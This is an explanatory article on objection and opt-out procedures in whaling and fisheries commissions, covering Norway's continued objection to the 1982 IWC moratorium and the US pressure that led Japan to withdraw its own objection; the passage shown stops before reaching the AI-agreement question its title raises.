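# Objection procedures in whaling and fisheries commissions, and what they imply for opt-outs from an AI agreement

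## What is an objection procedure, and why do whaling and fisheries treaties have one?

An objection procedure is a treaty clause that lets a member state opt out of a rule the other members have voted for, provided it gives formal notice by a deadline. The state stays in the treaty, with its vote and its other obligations, and the rule applies to every member that has not objected. Whaling and fisheries treaties often contain such a clause. They set up a commission of member states that meets regularly and can adopt rules, called measures, that bind the members without a new treaty. A measure might, for example, limit the season's catch.

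A commission can therefore adopt a binding measure that does not apply to the states whose conduct prompted it. In January 1959, for example, a limit on the number of large whales that factory fleets could take in the Antarctic came into force for the members of the International Whaling Commission, but not for Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan or the Soviet Union. These five had all objected, and they were the only countries with factory fleets there.

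### The problem of consent

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) explains that this was especially important for whaling because whalers exhausted the stocks near the coasts and moved to the high seas, the waters outside any country's control, where access could be limited only with the consent of the participating states. If one large whaling state refused a catch limit, it could take the whales that the others had spared.

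Governments can consent to each new rule by ratifying it, but ratification is slow, and catch limits have to change with the state of the stocks. According to Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, the whaling convention signed in September 1931 could not come into force until the United Kingdom ratified it in October 1934. Treaty drafters have found three faster ways to make rules.

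One decision rule is consensus, which Schatz (2024), in *Provisions for nullification of conservation and management measures in RFMO objection procedures*, defines as the absence of any formal objection at the time of the decision. No state is then bound by a measure that it formally opposed when the decision was made. But a single member can block any change, and critics complain that such bodies adopt only measures weak enough for every member to agree to. Defenders of consensus reply that members are more likely to accept what they have all agreed to, even if it is less ambitious.

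Another decision rule is a majority vote that binds all members, usually with a threshold of two thirds or three quarters. The commission can then act even when a member dissents. But a state that joins has to accept in advance rules that it cannot foresee and that may hurt its industry, so it may prefer to stay out.

The compromise is a majority vote with a right to object. A single member can't block a measure, but it can refuse to be bound by it. This kind of objection comes after the decision and frees only the objector, whereas an objection raised during a search for consensus stops the decision for everyone. Each member that opts out reduces the measure's coverage, and how much that matters depends on who objects.

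### Objection, reservation and withdrawal

An objection is a formal notice, given within a deadline, that lets a member avoid one measure while staying in the treaty. Norway, for example, objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and remains a member of the International Whaling Commission. An objection is one of three kinds of opt-out, meaning any lawful way for a state to avoid a measure.

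A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change one of its obligations under that treaty. Iceland made one against the same ban when it rejoined the whaling convention. The UK Government's policy paper *The International Whaling Commission* points out that the convention grants no explicit right to make reservations, although the general law of treaties recognises them. Their effect is therefore open to dispute. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, holds other members' replies to Iceland. Italy held that Iceland was not a party to the convention because of its reservation. Australia considered the reservation prohibited but accepted that the convention was in force between itself and Iceland.

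Withdrawal means leaving the treaty altogether after giving notice. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), a government that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June of the same year. Japan withdrew and resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019. Withdrawal frees a state from every measure, but the state also loses its vote.

### How Article V of the whaling convention works

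The convention is short, and its detailed rules on protected species, seasons, size limits and catches are in an annex, the Schedule, which has the same legal force as the rest of the treaty. Changing the main text requires a protocol that every party must ratify, as Holt notes. The Commission can change the Schedule with only a vote, under Article V, and parties have the right to object to these changes.

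The 1982 ban illustrates the timetable. The dates come from the circular in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1982) and from a later treaty note, *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*.

1. The Commission adopts an amendment by three quarters of the members voting. In July 1982 it adopted paragraph 10(e), the zero catch limit for commercial whaling that became known as the moratorium.
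2. The Commission notifies every member government, and the clock starts. The letter went out on 6 August 1982.
3. For 90 days any government may object. If none does, the amendment takes effect for all. The letter gave 4 November 1982 as the end of this period, and the amendments that had met no objection took effect on 5 November.
4. If even one government objects, the amendment stays suspended for every member for another 90 days, and any other government may now object too. For the moratorium this second period ran to 2 February 1983.
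5. If an objection arrives late in the second period, the other governments still have 30 days from its receipt in which to lodge their own. Only objections from within the second 90 days have this effect, so the whole process lasts 210 days at most. The moratorium needed no such extension.
6. The amendment takes effect for the governments that have not objected. The moratorium did so on 3 February 1983, for all members except Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union.
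7. An objector may withdraw its objection at any time, and the amendment then binds it as well. Peru did this on 22 July 1983. The article provides no way to object after the deadline, so a government that gives up its objection cannot take it back.

Schatz, writing about similar clauses in fisheries treaties, explains that the deadline is reopened because an objector may gain an advantage over competitors that still have to obey the measure. The extra time lets those competitors object too. It can also set off a chain of objections, even from states that voted for the measure.

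Article V does not require a government to give a reason for objecting. The International Whaling Commission's older web page *History and Purpose* describes the procedure as one for governments that consider their national interests or sovereignty unduly affected, but the convention contains no such test. The objecting government alone decides whether its objection is justified, and it does not have to adopt another limit in place of the one it refused.

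Lawyers have disagreed about whether a rule is binding if members can opt out of it. William Burke, a scholar of fisheries law, thought that amendments to the Schedule were more like recommendations, because any member could refuse them. Bowman (2008), in *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, rejects this and calls them conditional obligations, which bind every state that has not used the authorised procedure to exclude them. A member that votes against an amendment but misses the deadline to object has to obey it, whereas it could ignore a recommendation. Bowman's reading fits the text better, since the convention has a separate article for recommendations. It also means that amendments bind members by default, and a government has to take a deliberate and public step to get out.

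### Why the whaling states had this right

Gambell, who was Secretary to the Commission when it adopted the moratorium, calls the right to object an "escape clause". It was meant to free governments from regulations they considered harmful to their interests. Gambell concedes that it weakened or delayed some conservation measures, but doubts that governments would have approved the convention without it.

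This is an insider's judgement from almost half a century later, not a record of what the negotiators said in 1946, but other evidence supports it. Absent states had badly weakened the whaling agreements of the 1930s. Germany and Japan, then new to Antarctic whaling, did not join the 1931 convention. Japan also stayed out of its 1937 successor, arguing that its young industry should not face such restrictions. The 1946 convention could not come into force until six governments had ratified it, including the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of these five could have blocked the treaty by not ratifying it, and four of them had whaling fleets in the Antarctic in the years that followed.

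The UK Government wanted to abolish the right to object, but its policy paper accepted that objections and reservations had allowed otherwise "unnegotiable" treaties to function "more or less adequately".

### Objections to whale quotas before 1982

Governments used the right from the Commission's first years, often on small matters. Notes in the UK Government's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959) list several cases. France objected to a rule on factory ships working in coastal waters, and Australia objected to one on the season for sperm whales at land stations. Iceland and Denmark objected to a five-year ban on killing blue whales in the North Atlantic. The ban took effect for the other members in February 1955.

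The 1958 Antarctic catch limit was a more serious case. The Commission counted the catch in blue-whale units, each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The standing limit was 15,000 units a season, but in June 1958 the Commission voted to keep a lower limit of 14,500 for one more season. Only the Netherlands voted against, and one government abstained. According to the letters in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1958), the Netherlands objected in August and Norway in September, which suspended the amendment until 4 January 1959. The United Kingdom, Japan and the Soviet Union then objected during the second period. The last of these objections arrived so late that the 30-day rule moved the deadline to 28 January. The lower limit took effect the next day, but all the fleets it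 concerned were already exempt. This was the chain reaction that Schatz describes, and four of the five objectors had not voted against the measure.

An objection to an amendment leaves the older text in place, so the five objectors still had to respect the standing limit of 15,000 units. That was 500 units, or a little over 3 per cent, more than the amendment would have allowed them. An objection does much more damage when there is no older limit that still applies.

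The right to object did not keep every whaling state in the Commission. Norway and the Netherlands withdrew with effect from 30 June 1959. In its notice, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1959), Norway said it would cancel its withdrawal if the five Antarctic whaling nations agreed on how to divide the annual catch among themselves. Japan also gave notice, but took it back one day before it would have left. The convention forbids the Commission to allot quotas to individual ships or groups of ships, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the overall quota ran out. An objection could raise the limit that applied to a country, but it could not guarantee that country a share of the catch. According to Gambell, the Commission set no Antarctic catch limits for the next two seasons. The five countries agreed on national shares outside the Commission in 1962, and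 Norway and the Netherlands rejoined.

By 1973 Japan and the Soviet Union were the main users of the procedure. That June the Commission set a limit of 5,000 minke whales for the coming Antarctic season, divided the southern sperm whale catch among separate areas, and decided to end Antarctic fin whaling by 30 June 1976. Letters in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1973) show that both governments objected to the minke limit and the sperm whale areas, and that Japan also objected to the end of fin whaling. The three measures came into force for the other members on 2 January 1974. A written answer in Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Japan still had to observe the fin whale quota for the 1973/74 season. That quota was in the same paragraph of the Schedule as the minke limit and the end date for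 fin whaling, so a government could object to parts of a paragraph and remain bound by the rest.

Holt, a critic of the procedure, writes that whaling states used it increasingly, sometimes against decisions they had themselves voted for.

### Fisheries bodies and the Fish Stocks Agreement

Fisheries treaties have the same problem of consent. A regional fisheries body is a commission that manages fish stocks in a particular sea area; many are called regional fisheries management organisations, or RFMOs. Some only give advice, while others adopt binding measures, such as a total allowable catch, the tonnage of a stock that all members together may take in a year. In the early 2000s, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reviewed eleven commissions with regulatory powers, including the International Whaling Commission, and found that most allowed objections.

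The main global treaty behind these bodies is the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995. It covers straddling stocks, which occur both in a coastal state's waters and on the high seas beyond, and highly migratory species such as tuna. Schatz counts sixteen fisheries bodies and arrangements within its scope, eight that decide by consensus and eight that can vote. Seven of the eight that can vote give members a right to object, as do two of the consensus bodies. In those two, the right helps members that missed the meeting or whose governments find afterwards that their delegations agreed to too much.

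The agreement requires states to settle on decision-making procedures that allow measures to pass "in a timely and effective manner", but it does not prohibit objections. It does weaken the old argument for them. Under Article 8(3), a party that wants to fish a stock managed by a regional body must join that body or apply its measures. Schatz concludes that commissions now have less need to offer a right to object in order to attract fishing states, since those states can no longer fish freely from outside. This holds only for parties to the agreement, and FAO observes that not every member of a regional body is one. A party can also meet its duty by joining a body and then object to the body's measures, if that body's treaty still allows it.

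## How did Norway stay outside the 1982 whaling moratorium while remaining a member?

Norway has never withdrawn its objection to the moratorium, so the ban does not bind it, and Norway remains a voting member of the Commission. The Norwegian government stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season and allowed it again in 1993. It has set its own quotas since then, and in 2026 Norwegian whalers caught a quarter of the quota.

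### The text of paragraph 10(e) and the vote

Paragraph 10(e), which appears in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, has two parts. The first sets catch limits for commercial whaling at zero for all stocks. It applied to pelagic whaling, done by factory fleets on the high seas, from the 1985/86 season and to coastal whaling from the 1986 season. Whalers had about three years to wind down. At the same meeting, the Commission still allowed whalers to catch 7,072 minke whales, a small and relatively numerous species, in the coming Antarctic season.

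Under the second part, the Commission was to carry out, by 1990 at the latest, a "comprehensive assessment" of how the decision had affected the stocks, and to consider changing the paragraph and setting other catch limits.

The amendment passed in July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Norway voted against it. Abstentions do not count towards the three-quarters threshold, so the amendment needed 24 of the 32 votes and received 25. It would have failed if two of the five abstaining members had voted against it.

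The Commission promised only to consider other catch limits, so the moratorium's zero catch limit remains until three quarters of the voting members agree to replace it. The Commission's Scientific Committee finished a new method for calculating sustainable catches in 1994, and the Commission accepted it. But the members decided not to use it until they had also agreed on inspection and enforcement. In *Frozen in Time*, a report for three animal protection groups, Altherr, O'Connell and colleagues (2016) describe how those talks failed in 2006 and put much of the blame on Norway, Iceland and Japan, which resisted a fully international observer scheme. The moratorium is still in place, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, a US government page.

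### What became of the four objections

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) table *Total catches* lists catches since the 1985/86 season and separates whaling under objection from research whaling and aboriginal hunting. The totals below are sums of its yearly figures to 2022.

| Objector | What became of the objection | Whales caught under objection |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Withdrawn in stages in 1987 and 1988 | 5,519 |
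| Norway | Still stands | 16,127 |
| Peru | Withdrawn in July 1983 | None |
| Soviet Union | Still stands, now held by Russia | 6,056 |

Soviet fleets caught 3,028 minke whales in the Antarctic in each of the 1985/86 and 1986/87 seasons. After that, the table shows no commercial catch by the Soviet Union or Russia, only the hunt by indigenous communities in Chukotka, in the Russian Far East, which took 124 gray whales in 2022. The Commission permits that hunt under separate rules.

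According to the International Whaling Commission's treaty note, paragraph 10(e) still does not bind Russia. Russia has little reason to withdraw its objection, since keeping it unused is no burden and Russia could not lodge it again. As far as the moratorium is concerned, Russia could resume commercial whaling without leaving the Commission or asking for its consent.

### Norway's halt in 1987 and return in 1993

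Norway had to object twice, first to the moratorium, in paragraph 10(e), and then to the Commission's 1985 decision to class the minke whales of the Northeast Atlantic as a protection stock (Biuw and Øien 2026, *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026*, quota advice for Norway's Institute of Marine Research). That category rules out commercial whaling with or without a moratorium, so the first objection would have been of little use to Norway's whalers without the second.

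In the decade before the ban, Norway caught about 2,000 minke whales a year. Under its objection it took 379 in 1986 and 373 in 1987. The government then suspended the commercial hunt and set up a research programme, partly to estimate the size of the stock. It had announced the suspension in July 1986, when the United States was threatening trade sanctions.

From 1988 to 1994, Norwegian whalers killed 289 minke whales under research permits, which the convention allows despite the moratorium. Commercial whaling resumed in 1993 with a catch of 157. Norway needed no permission to resume because it had kept its objection to the moratorium when it paused commercial whaling. The commercial catch rose to 625 in 1998 and to 736 in 2014, the highest since whaling resumed.

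### How Norway sets its own quotas

Because neither the moratorium nor the protection status applied to Norway, it had no catch limit from the Commission for this stock. Its government chose to base quotas on the Revised Management Procedure, which the Scientific Committee had finished in 1994. The procedure calculates a catch limit from past catches and from population surveys, which Norway carries out in six-year cycles. Scientists test the procedure on simulated whale populations to see whether the stock would reach a long-term target despite errors in the data.

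The target is a percentage of the whale population that the sea could support without hunting, so a lower target allows a larger catch. According to Biuw and Øien, the Scientific Committee offered the Commission three targets it considered acceptable, 60, 66 and 72 per cent. The Commission chose 72. Norway based its first quotas on a target at or near that level, but lowered the target to 66 per cent in 2001, then to 62, and finally to 60.

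Altherr and colleagues note that the first two reductions in the target came when the old target would have lowered the quota, the first time because whalers had killed a high proportion of females and the second because a new survey had found fewer whales. The 60 per cent target is within the range that the scientists had accepted. But a target does little to restrain a government that can lower it whenever it considers the resulting quota too small.

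Norway also departs from the procedure in how it carries over unused quotas. The procedure allows a small area's unused quota to be added to that area's quota for the next season, within the same six-year period. Norway pools the quotas of four such areas, from the North Sea to the Barents Sea, and carries over the whole unused amount. The Scientific Committee has not tested this practice, and Biuw and Øien say it is uncertain whether it is compatible with sustainable management under the procedure.

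The 2026 quota depended on this choice. The basic quota for each year from 2022 to 2027 is 917 whales: 664 in the pooled areas and 253 around the island of Jan Mayen. By the end of 2025, whalers had left 724 whales of the pooled quota uncaught. The institute presented three options:

- 917 whales, with no carry-over
- 1,152 whales, with carry-over from 2025 only
- 1,641 whales, with carry-over from all four years

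The institute recommended the largest figure but suggested reviewing the practice before the next basic quota applies in 2028. Norway's Marine Mammal Advisory Board preferred 1,152 as a precaution, because nobody had established what would happen if whalers caught several years' unused quota at once (Moan, Biuw and colleagues, 2025, *Sjøpattedyrutvalget 2025*). The government set the quota at 1,641 (*Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*, an article by the whale conservation charity ORCA), and the Commission had no part in the decision.

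### Which duties still bind Norway

Norway's two objections do not affect the Schedule's protection of blue, humpback and right whales in the North Atlantic, or the whale sanctuaries in the Indian and Southern Oceans. The IWC table lists only minke whales in Norway's commercial catch.

Norway is also bound by paragraph 27(b) of the Schedule, because it never objected to it. The paragraph requires governments to tell the Commission how much oil, meal and other products their whalers obtain. Altherr and colleagues accuse Norway of failing to do this.

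Several other rules do not bind Norway. The Commission never wrote the Revised Management Procedure into the Schedule, so Norway can use a lower target. It can also decide how to supervise its whalers. Until 2003 every Norwegian whaling vessel carried a national inspector. The government halved this coverage in 2004 and replaced the inspectors in 2007 with an electronic device that logs the vessel's position and harpoon firings.

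Altherr and colleagues argue that Norway's whaling also conflicts with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Norway ratified in 1996. Article 65 requires states to cooperate in conserving marine mammals and, for whales, to work through the appropriate international organisations. This argument is hard to sustain because Norway remains a member of the Commission, uses a right that the whaling convention gives it, and submits its population estimates to the Scientific Committee.

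In 1992 Norway founded another forum, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO), with Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) that year, but Norway stayed. By 2013 Norway described NAMMCO as more of a supplement to the IWC than an alternative.

### How the Commission responded

The Commission could not force Norway to stop whaling, because Norway could have objected to any new binding rule, as it had in 1985. The Commission therefore turned to resolutions, which are only recommendations.

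Between 1988 and 1993 the International Whaling Commission passed five resolutions on Norway's research whaling. Most of them asked the government to reconsider its plans, and in the first the Commission found that Norway's proposal did not meet all its criteria for research. In 1994 the Commission welcomed Norway's decision to issue no more research permits. In 1995 it called on Norway to reconsider its objection and to "halt immediately all whaling activities". Norway caught 218 whales that year and 388 the next.

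The Commission repeated the call in 2001 and also asked Norway to reconsider its lower target. Altherr and colleagues found that over the next fifteen years it passed no resolution directly addressing Norwegian whaling, though it passed several on Japan's. Other governments occasionally made diplomatic protests, including a joint one by twelve countries in 2006 and one by the United States in 2009. Norwegian officials and media took the Commission's silence as acceptance, but it may equally have been silent because its resolutions had not changed Norway's conduct and it had nothing stronger to use.

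### Why whalers do not fill the quota

The quota and the catch have moved in opposite directions. The figures to 2025 come from Biuw and Øien. For 2026, RTL's *Norwegen* (2026) cites official figures for a catch of more than 400, and Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026) gives the exact catch and the quota.

| Year | Quota | Catch | Share of quota caught |
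|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 671 | 625 | 93% |
| 2006 | 1,052 | 544 | 52% |
| 2014 | 1,286 | 736 | 57% |
| 2022 | 917 | 581 | 63% |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 507 | 51% |
| 2024 | 1,157 | 415 | 36% |
| 2025 | 1,406 | 429 | 31% |
| 2026 | 1,641 | 418 | 25% |

The quota has grown since 2022 because catches have been small and each year's unused quota from the pooled areas carries over into the next year's total.

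The fleet has also shrunk, from 34 whaling vessels in 1998 to 22 in 2015. In 2025 only 10 boats took part, and three of them accounted for 65 per cent of the catch, according to Moan and colleagues.

Weak demand is one reason. By 2011 fewer than 5 per cent of Norwegians regularly ate whale meat, and a market study had found that consumers thought it old-fashioned. Altherr and colleagues estimate that the government spent at least 20 million US dollars supporting the industry between 1993 and 2009. In some years the subsidies equalled at least half the value of the whale meat landed.

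Norway's objection to the moratorium did not let its whalers sell abroad. In 1986 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, extended its ban on commercial trade to minke whales. Norway had to opt out of that decision separately through a reservation, which works much like an objection. Its exports began in 2002 and totalled about 234 tonnes by 2015, most of it sold to Japan.

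Demand may not explain the whole decline. Moan and colleagues suggest that the low catch in 2025 may be partly due to whales moving east into Russian waters, where Norwegian boats cannot hunt.

### Norway's case and its critics' case

Norway argues that its minke whales are abundant. Biuw and Øien estimate the Northeast Atlantic stock at 104,692 for 2014–2019, up from 80,407 for 1996–2001, though they regard it as stable over that period. Norway's 2021 red list classes the species as "Least Concern", according to NAMMCO's *Common Minke Whale*. The 2026 catch of 418 is about 0.4 per cent of the estimate, so the hunt at its present size is unlikely to endanger the stock.

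Norway also maintains that the ban lacked scientific support, because it set a catch limit of zero for every stock, whatever its condition. The 1982 amendments give this argument some support, because alongside the future ban the Commission set separate limits for individual stocks and still allowed catches from several of them.

The argument was weaker at the time for Norway's own stock. The Scientific Committee worried about how many whales Norwegian boats were catching for a given effort, and the Commission protected the stock in 1985. Scientists later discredited this way of judging a stock, but the surveys behind today's estimates began only in 1995, thirteen years after the moratorium vote.

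Norway's legal position is strong. Even Altherr and colleagues, who call the objection defiance, accept that Article V permits it. In November 2026 the fisheries minister said the government had no plans to end a "lawful and sustainable" harvest (Kehayova 2026, *Hvorfor fortsetter Norge å fange hval?*). The minister has also argued that whaling helps keep the ecosystem in balance because whales eat fish. Altherr and colleagues reply that many researchers, including Norwegians, see no need to cull whales for the sake of fisheries.

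*End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, credits the ban with saving several great whale species from extinction and letting some populations recover. This is a good reason to keep the ban, but it does not show that Norway's hunt harms minke whales. Critics have a better case against Norway's freedom to judge itself. The government lowered its conservation target when the old one would have reduced the quota, and it carries over unused quotas in a way the Scientific Committee has not tested. The Committee can review Norway's population estimates, but neither it nor the Commission can overrule the quota.

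## Why did Japan withdraw its objection when Norway kept its own?

Japan withdrew its objection because the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, where Japanese boats caught about $500 million worth of fish a year. Norway did not fish there, so the United States could not threaten it in the same way. Both countries also risked an American embargo on their fish exports. That risk probably contributed to Norway's pause in commercial whaling, but Norway kept the objection that later allowed it to resume.

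### Two American laws against lawful whaling

The older law, the Pelly Amendment of 1971, grew out of a dispute about salmon. In 1969 a fisheries commission for the Northwest Atlantic set quotas of zero for salmon fishing on the high seas. Denmark, Germany and Norway objected, as the commission's treaty allowed. Congress passed the amendment mainly to pressure Denmark, so its first targets were states that had objected lawfully.

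The law works in two steps, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in a 1986 whaling case. First, the Secretary of Commerce certifies to the president that a country's nationals are fishing in a way that diminishes the effectiveness of an international conservation programme. The president may then ban imports of fish products from that country, or do nothing. An official summary, *Pelly Amendment*, adds that any ban must be consistent with GATT, the main agreement on world trade.

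The threat alone was enough for Denmark. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (1986), the Danish government agreed in 1972 to phase out its high-seas salmon fishing over four years, and the Secretary never certified Denmark.

In 1974 the Secretary certified Japan and the Soviet Union for exceeding the 1973 Antarctic minke limit, even though, as Environmental Law Reporter (2011) notes, their objections had freed them from it. President Ford imposed no embargo, and *United States Whale Policy* (Larson 1987) reports that both governments agreed to follow the Commission's later rules. By 1979 the United States had certified whaling nations five times, each time obtaining a promise and imposing no sanctions, and Congress had grown impatient.

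The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 therefore made one penalty automatic. Since 1976 the United States had controlled fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and could allocate to foreign fleets the fish that American boats would not catch. Under the new law, if the Secretary of Commerce certified a country over whaling, the Secretary of State had to cut that country's allocation by at least half. The country could lose the rest if it did not change its conduct within a year. The president could not waive the cut, but the Secretary of Commerce still decided whether to certify a country.

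### The Baldrige–Murazumi agreement

The dispute with Japan began with sperm whales, before the moratorium took effect. In 1981 the Commission set a catch limit of zero for a North Pacific stock that only Japanese whalers hunted. Japan objected. The Commission then allowed Japan 450 whales in the 1982 season and 400 in the 1983 one, but this allowance ran out in 1984. Japan's objection left it free to continue hunting, but that autumn the United States warned that it might apply both laws.

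Japan's whaling and fishing associations, which were parties to the court case that followed, estimated that losing half the allocation would cost Japanese nationals $1.8 billion. That is more than three times the value of a year's catch in American waters, so the estimate presumably included later years or losses on shore.

The catch at stake was a few hundred sperm whales a year, along with minke and Bryde's whales. Time's *Stirring Up a Whale of a Storm* reported that the Japanese whaling industry employed more than 50,000 people. That figure must include many people besides the crews, since the article describes a fleet of four ships.

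A U.S. State Department document describes an earlier plan, which Japan had considered, to let sperm whaling die out. Japan would build no new whaling vessels, and the hunt would shrink as ships wore out and whalers retired. The Japanese side warned that U.S. certification during the talks would make such concessions impossible.

The final talks took place in Washington from 1 to 12 November 1984. On 13 November, Yasushi Murazumi, Japan's chargé d'affaires, and Malcolm Baldrige, the Secretary of Commerce, exchanged letters. In his letter, which IKA-Net reproduces in Japanese, Murazumi maintained that the sperm whale ban did not bind Japan, but he recognised that Japan needed to take steps, including withdrawing its objection, to avoid a confrontation. He asked for more time in order to limit the hardship for whalers. He also asked for a promise not to certify Japan.

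The agreement had two stages. In both, Japan's withdrawal would take effect on 1 April 1988. In return, the United States would not certify Japan for a limited amount of whaling before that date.

| Objection to be withdrawn | Deadline for Japan's notice | Whaling the United States would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale ban | 13 December 1984 | 400 sperm whales in each of the 1984 and 1985 coastal seasons |
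| Moratorium | 1 April 1985 | 200 sperm whales in each of the 1986 and 1987 coastal seasons, and other species within limits acceptable to the United States |

Japan completed the first stage on 11 December 1984, but the second was still open. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, the US Commerce Department announced that all Japanese whaling would end by 1988, and Japan denied having agreed to this. The two governments may have described the agreement differently because the second stage was still open.

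Opinion in the United States was also divided. Senator Bob Packwood, who had sponsored the 1979 law, called the agreement the best the country could get, according to the U.S. State Department's *Night Note to President Reagan* (1984). Craig Van Note, who led a consortium of animal-welfare groups, told *Time* it was "an absolute sellout".

Conservation groups sued on 8 November 1984, five days before the exchange of letters, to force Baldrige to certify Japan (Zimmerman 1987, *Baldrige/Murazumi Agreement*). A district court ordered him to do so in March 1985. In April Japan announced that it would withdraw its objection to the moratorium if the US government got this order reversed. An appeals court upheld the order in August, so the second stage now depended on the Supreme Court.

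The Supreme Court reversed the order on 30 June 1986, and Japan then withdrew its objection. A note to the Schedule gives three dates on which the withdrawal took effect:

- 1 May 1987 for pelagic whaling
- 1 October 1987 for coastal whaling of minke and Bryde's whales
- 1 April 1988 for coastal whaling of sperm whales

Japan could not reverse this step if American pressure later eased.

### The Supreme Court's decision

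The question in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* was whether Baldrige had to certify Japan. The conservation groups argued that he did, because whaling above the Commission's limits always diminished the effectiveness of the whaling convention. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four.

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, noted that neither law defined "diminish the effectiveness" or required the Secretary to certify every departure from a catch limit. He reasoned that when a law is ambiguous, courts should accept a reasonable interpretation by the department that administers it. He also cited a congressional committee, which wrote in a 1978 report that an isolated violation would not ordinarily justify certification. In 1979 Congress made the fishing cut automatic but kept the old test for certification.

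White noted that Japan had objected and was not breaching the convention. Baldrige could reasonably decide that a fixed end to Japan's commercial whaling would do more for whales than sanctions that might not stop it. But the majority did not treat Baldrige's freedom as unlimited. The government had not claimed that it could refuse certification for reasons unrelated to conservation, or overlook deliberate violations by members that had never objected.

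Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Baldrige had already reached the conclusion that required him to certify Japan. In July 1984 Baldrige had written to Packwood that any commercial whaling after the moratorium took effect would "clearly diminish the effectiveness of the IWC". Marshall added that Baldrige presumably would not have threatened to certify Japan unless he believed he had grounds to do so. In Marshall's view, Baldrige had replaced the penalty Congress chose with one he preferred. Congress had passed the 1979 law because presidents kept accepting promises of good behaviour instead of imposing penalties.

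The dissent also pointed out that Japan had promised to withdraw an objection, which was not the same as promising to stop whaling. When Justice William Brennan raised this at the hearing, the government's lawyer, Arnold Burns, replied that Japan would abide by the moratorium and that in practice this meant an end to commercial whaling (U.S. Supreme Court, *Official Transcript Proceedings Before the Supreme Court of the United States*, 1986). Marshall's doubt proved justified, because a Japanese fleet was killing minke whales in the Antarctic under a research permit before the last of the three dates.

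The majority's reading fits the text of the laws better, while Marshall's better fits Congress's reason for passing the second law. But a victory for the conservation groups would probably have left Japan's objection in place, because Japan had agreed to withdraw it only if it avoided certification. The threat of certification was strong because it would have automatically cut Japan's fishing, and the United States could bargain with that threat because it could choose whether to certify.

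### How the United States lost its leverage over Japan

On 9 February 1988 Baldrige's successor, William Verity, certified Japan under both laws for its research whaling. The law allowed foreign fleets to catch only the surplus that American boats did not use, and Japan's share of it was already zero that year. The automatic penalty, a 50 per cent cut in that share, therefore had no effect, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) called it "largely symbolic" for this reason.

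The value of the allocation had apparently been falling for some time. In *Japanese whaling sparks cry for U.S. sanctions*, a September 1987 news report, the conservationist William Reilly estimated that halving Japan's quota would cost it "tens of millions of dollars". This was far below the 1.8 billion the Japanese associations had claimed, though both figures came from interested parties.

Verity (1988), in *Letter From Secretary of Commerce Verity to President Reagan*, recommended the strongest fishing sanction available. Reagan agreed and withheld all of Japan's fishing privileges. According to his letter to Congress (White House, 1988), this meant refusing Japan's requests to catch 3,000 tonnes of sea snails and 5,000 tonnes of Pacific whiting, and barring Japan from future allocations. Sumi (1989), in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States*, judged that the decision did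 not significantly affect Japan's fishing industry.

Reagan could still have banned imports under the Pelly Amendment, and Japan had sold the United States more than half a billion dollars' worth of fish products in 1986. On Verity's advice, he chose not to. The United States had therefore lost the penalty that a president could not waive, and the one that remained depended on a president's willingness to start a trade dispute. When the Secretary certified Japan again in September 2000, the fishing sanction was a refusal to negotiate a new fisheries agreement, according to the White House's *Japanese Research Whaling* (2000).

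### The certifications of Norway

The United States certified Norway four times between 1986 and 1993, twice over commercial whaling and twice over research whaling.

| Date of certification | Reason | President's response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 1986 | Commercial whaling under objection | Reagan imposed no sanctions after Norway announced a suspension |
| 19 October 1990 | Research whaling | Bush imposed no sanctions, citing better research and a smaller catch |
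| 26 October 1992 | Research whaling | Bush imposed no sanctions and asked for more talks |
| 5 August 1993 | Return to commercial whaling | Clinton called sanctions justified but delayed them |

The first US certification of Norway came closest to repeating the bargain with Japan. Less than four weeks later, on 3 July 1986, Norway announced its suspension of whaling. In his report to Congress (White House, 1986), Reagan accepted the suspension and imposed no sanctions, on the premise that Norway would not resume whaling without the Commission's approval. The certification was to continue until Norway withdrew its objections or the Commission allowed whaling again. But certification without sanctions did Norway little harm, and it kept its objections.

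President George H. W. Bush had a stronger case for withholding sanctions in 1990, because Norway had reduced its research catch from 68 whales to five (Bush (1990)). Two years later, Norway had taken 95 whales for research and had announced that it would resume commercial whaling in 1993 whatever the Commission decided. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Whaling Activities of Norway*, Bush warned of "grave consequences" for the Commission's work but again imposed no sanctions (Bush (1992)).

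Norway resumed whaling as announced. In *Message to the Congress on Whaling Activities of Norway*, Clinton (1993) judged this serious enough for sanctions and ordered a list of Norwegian seafood products that an embargo might cover. He delayed the embargo until the United States had exhausted its efforts at persuasion. Those efforts were still under way four years later, according to a press release from the US ocean agency, NOAA (1997).

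### Which explanation fits both cases?

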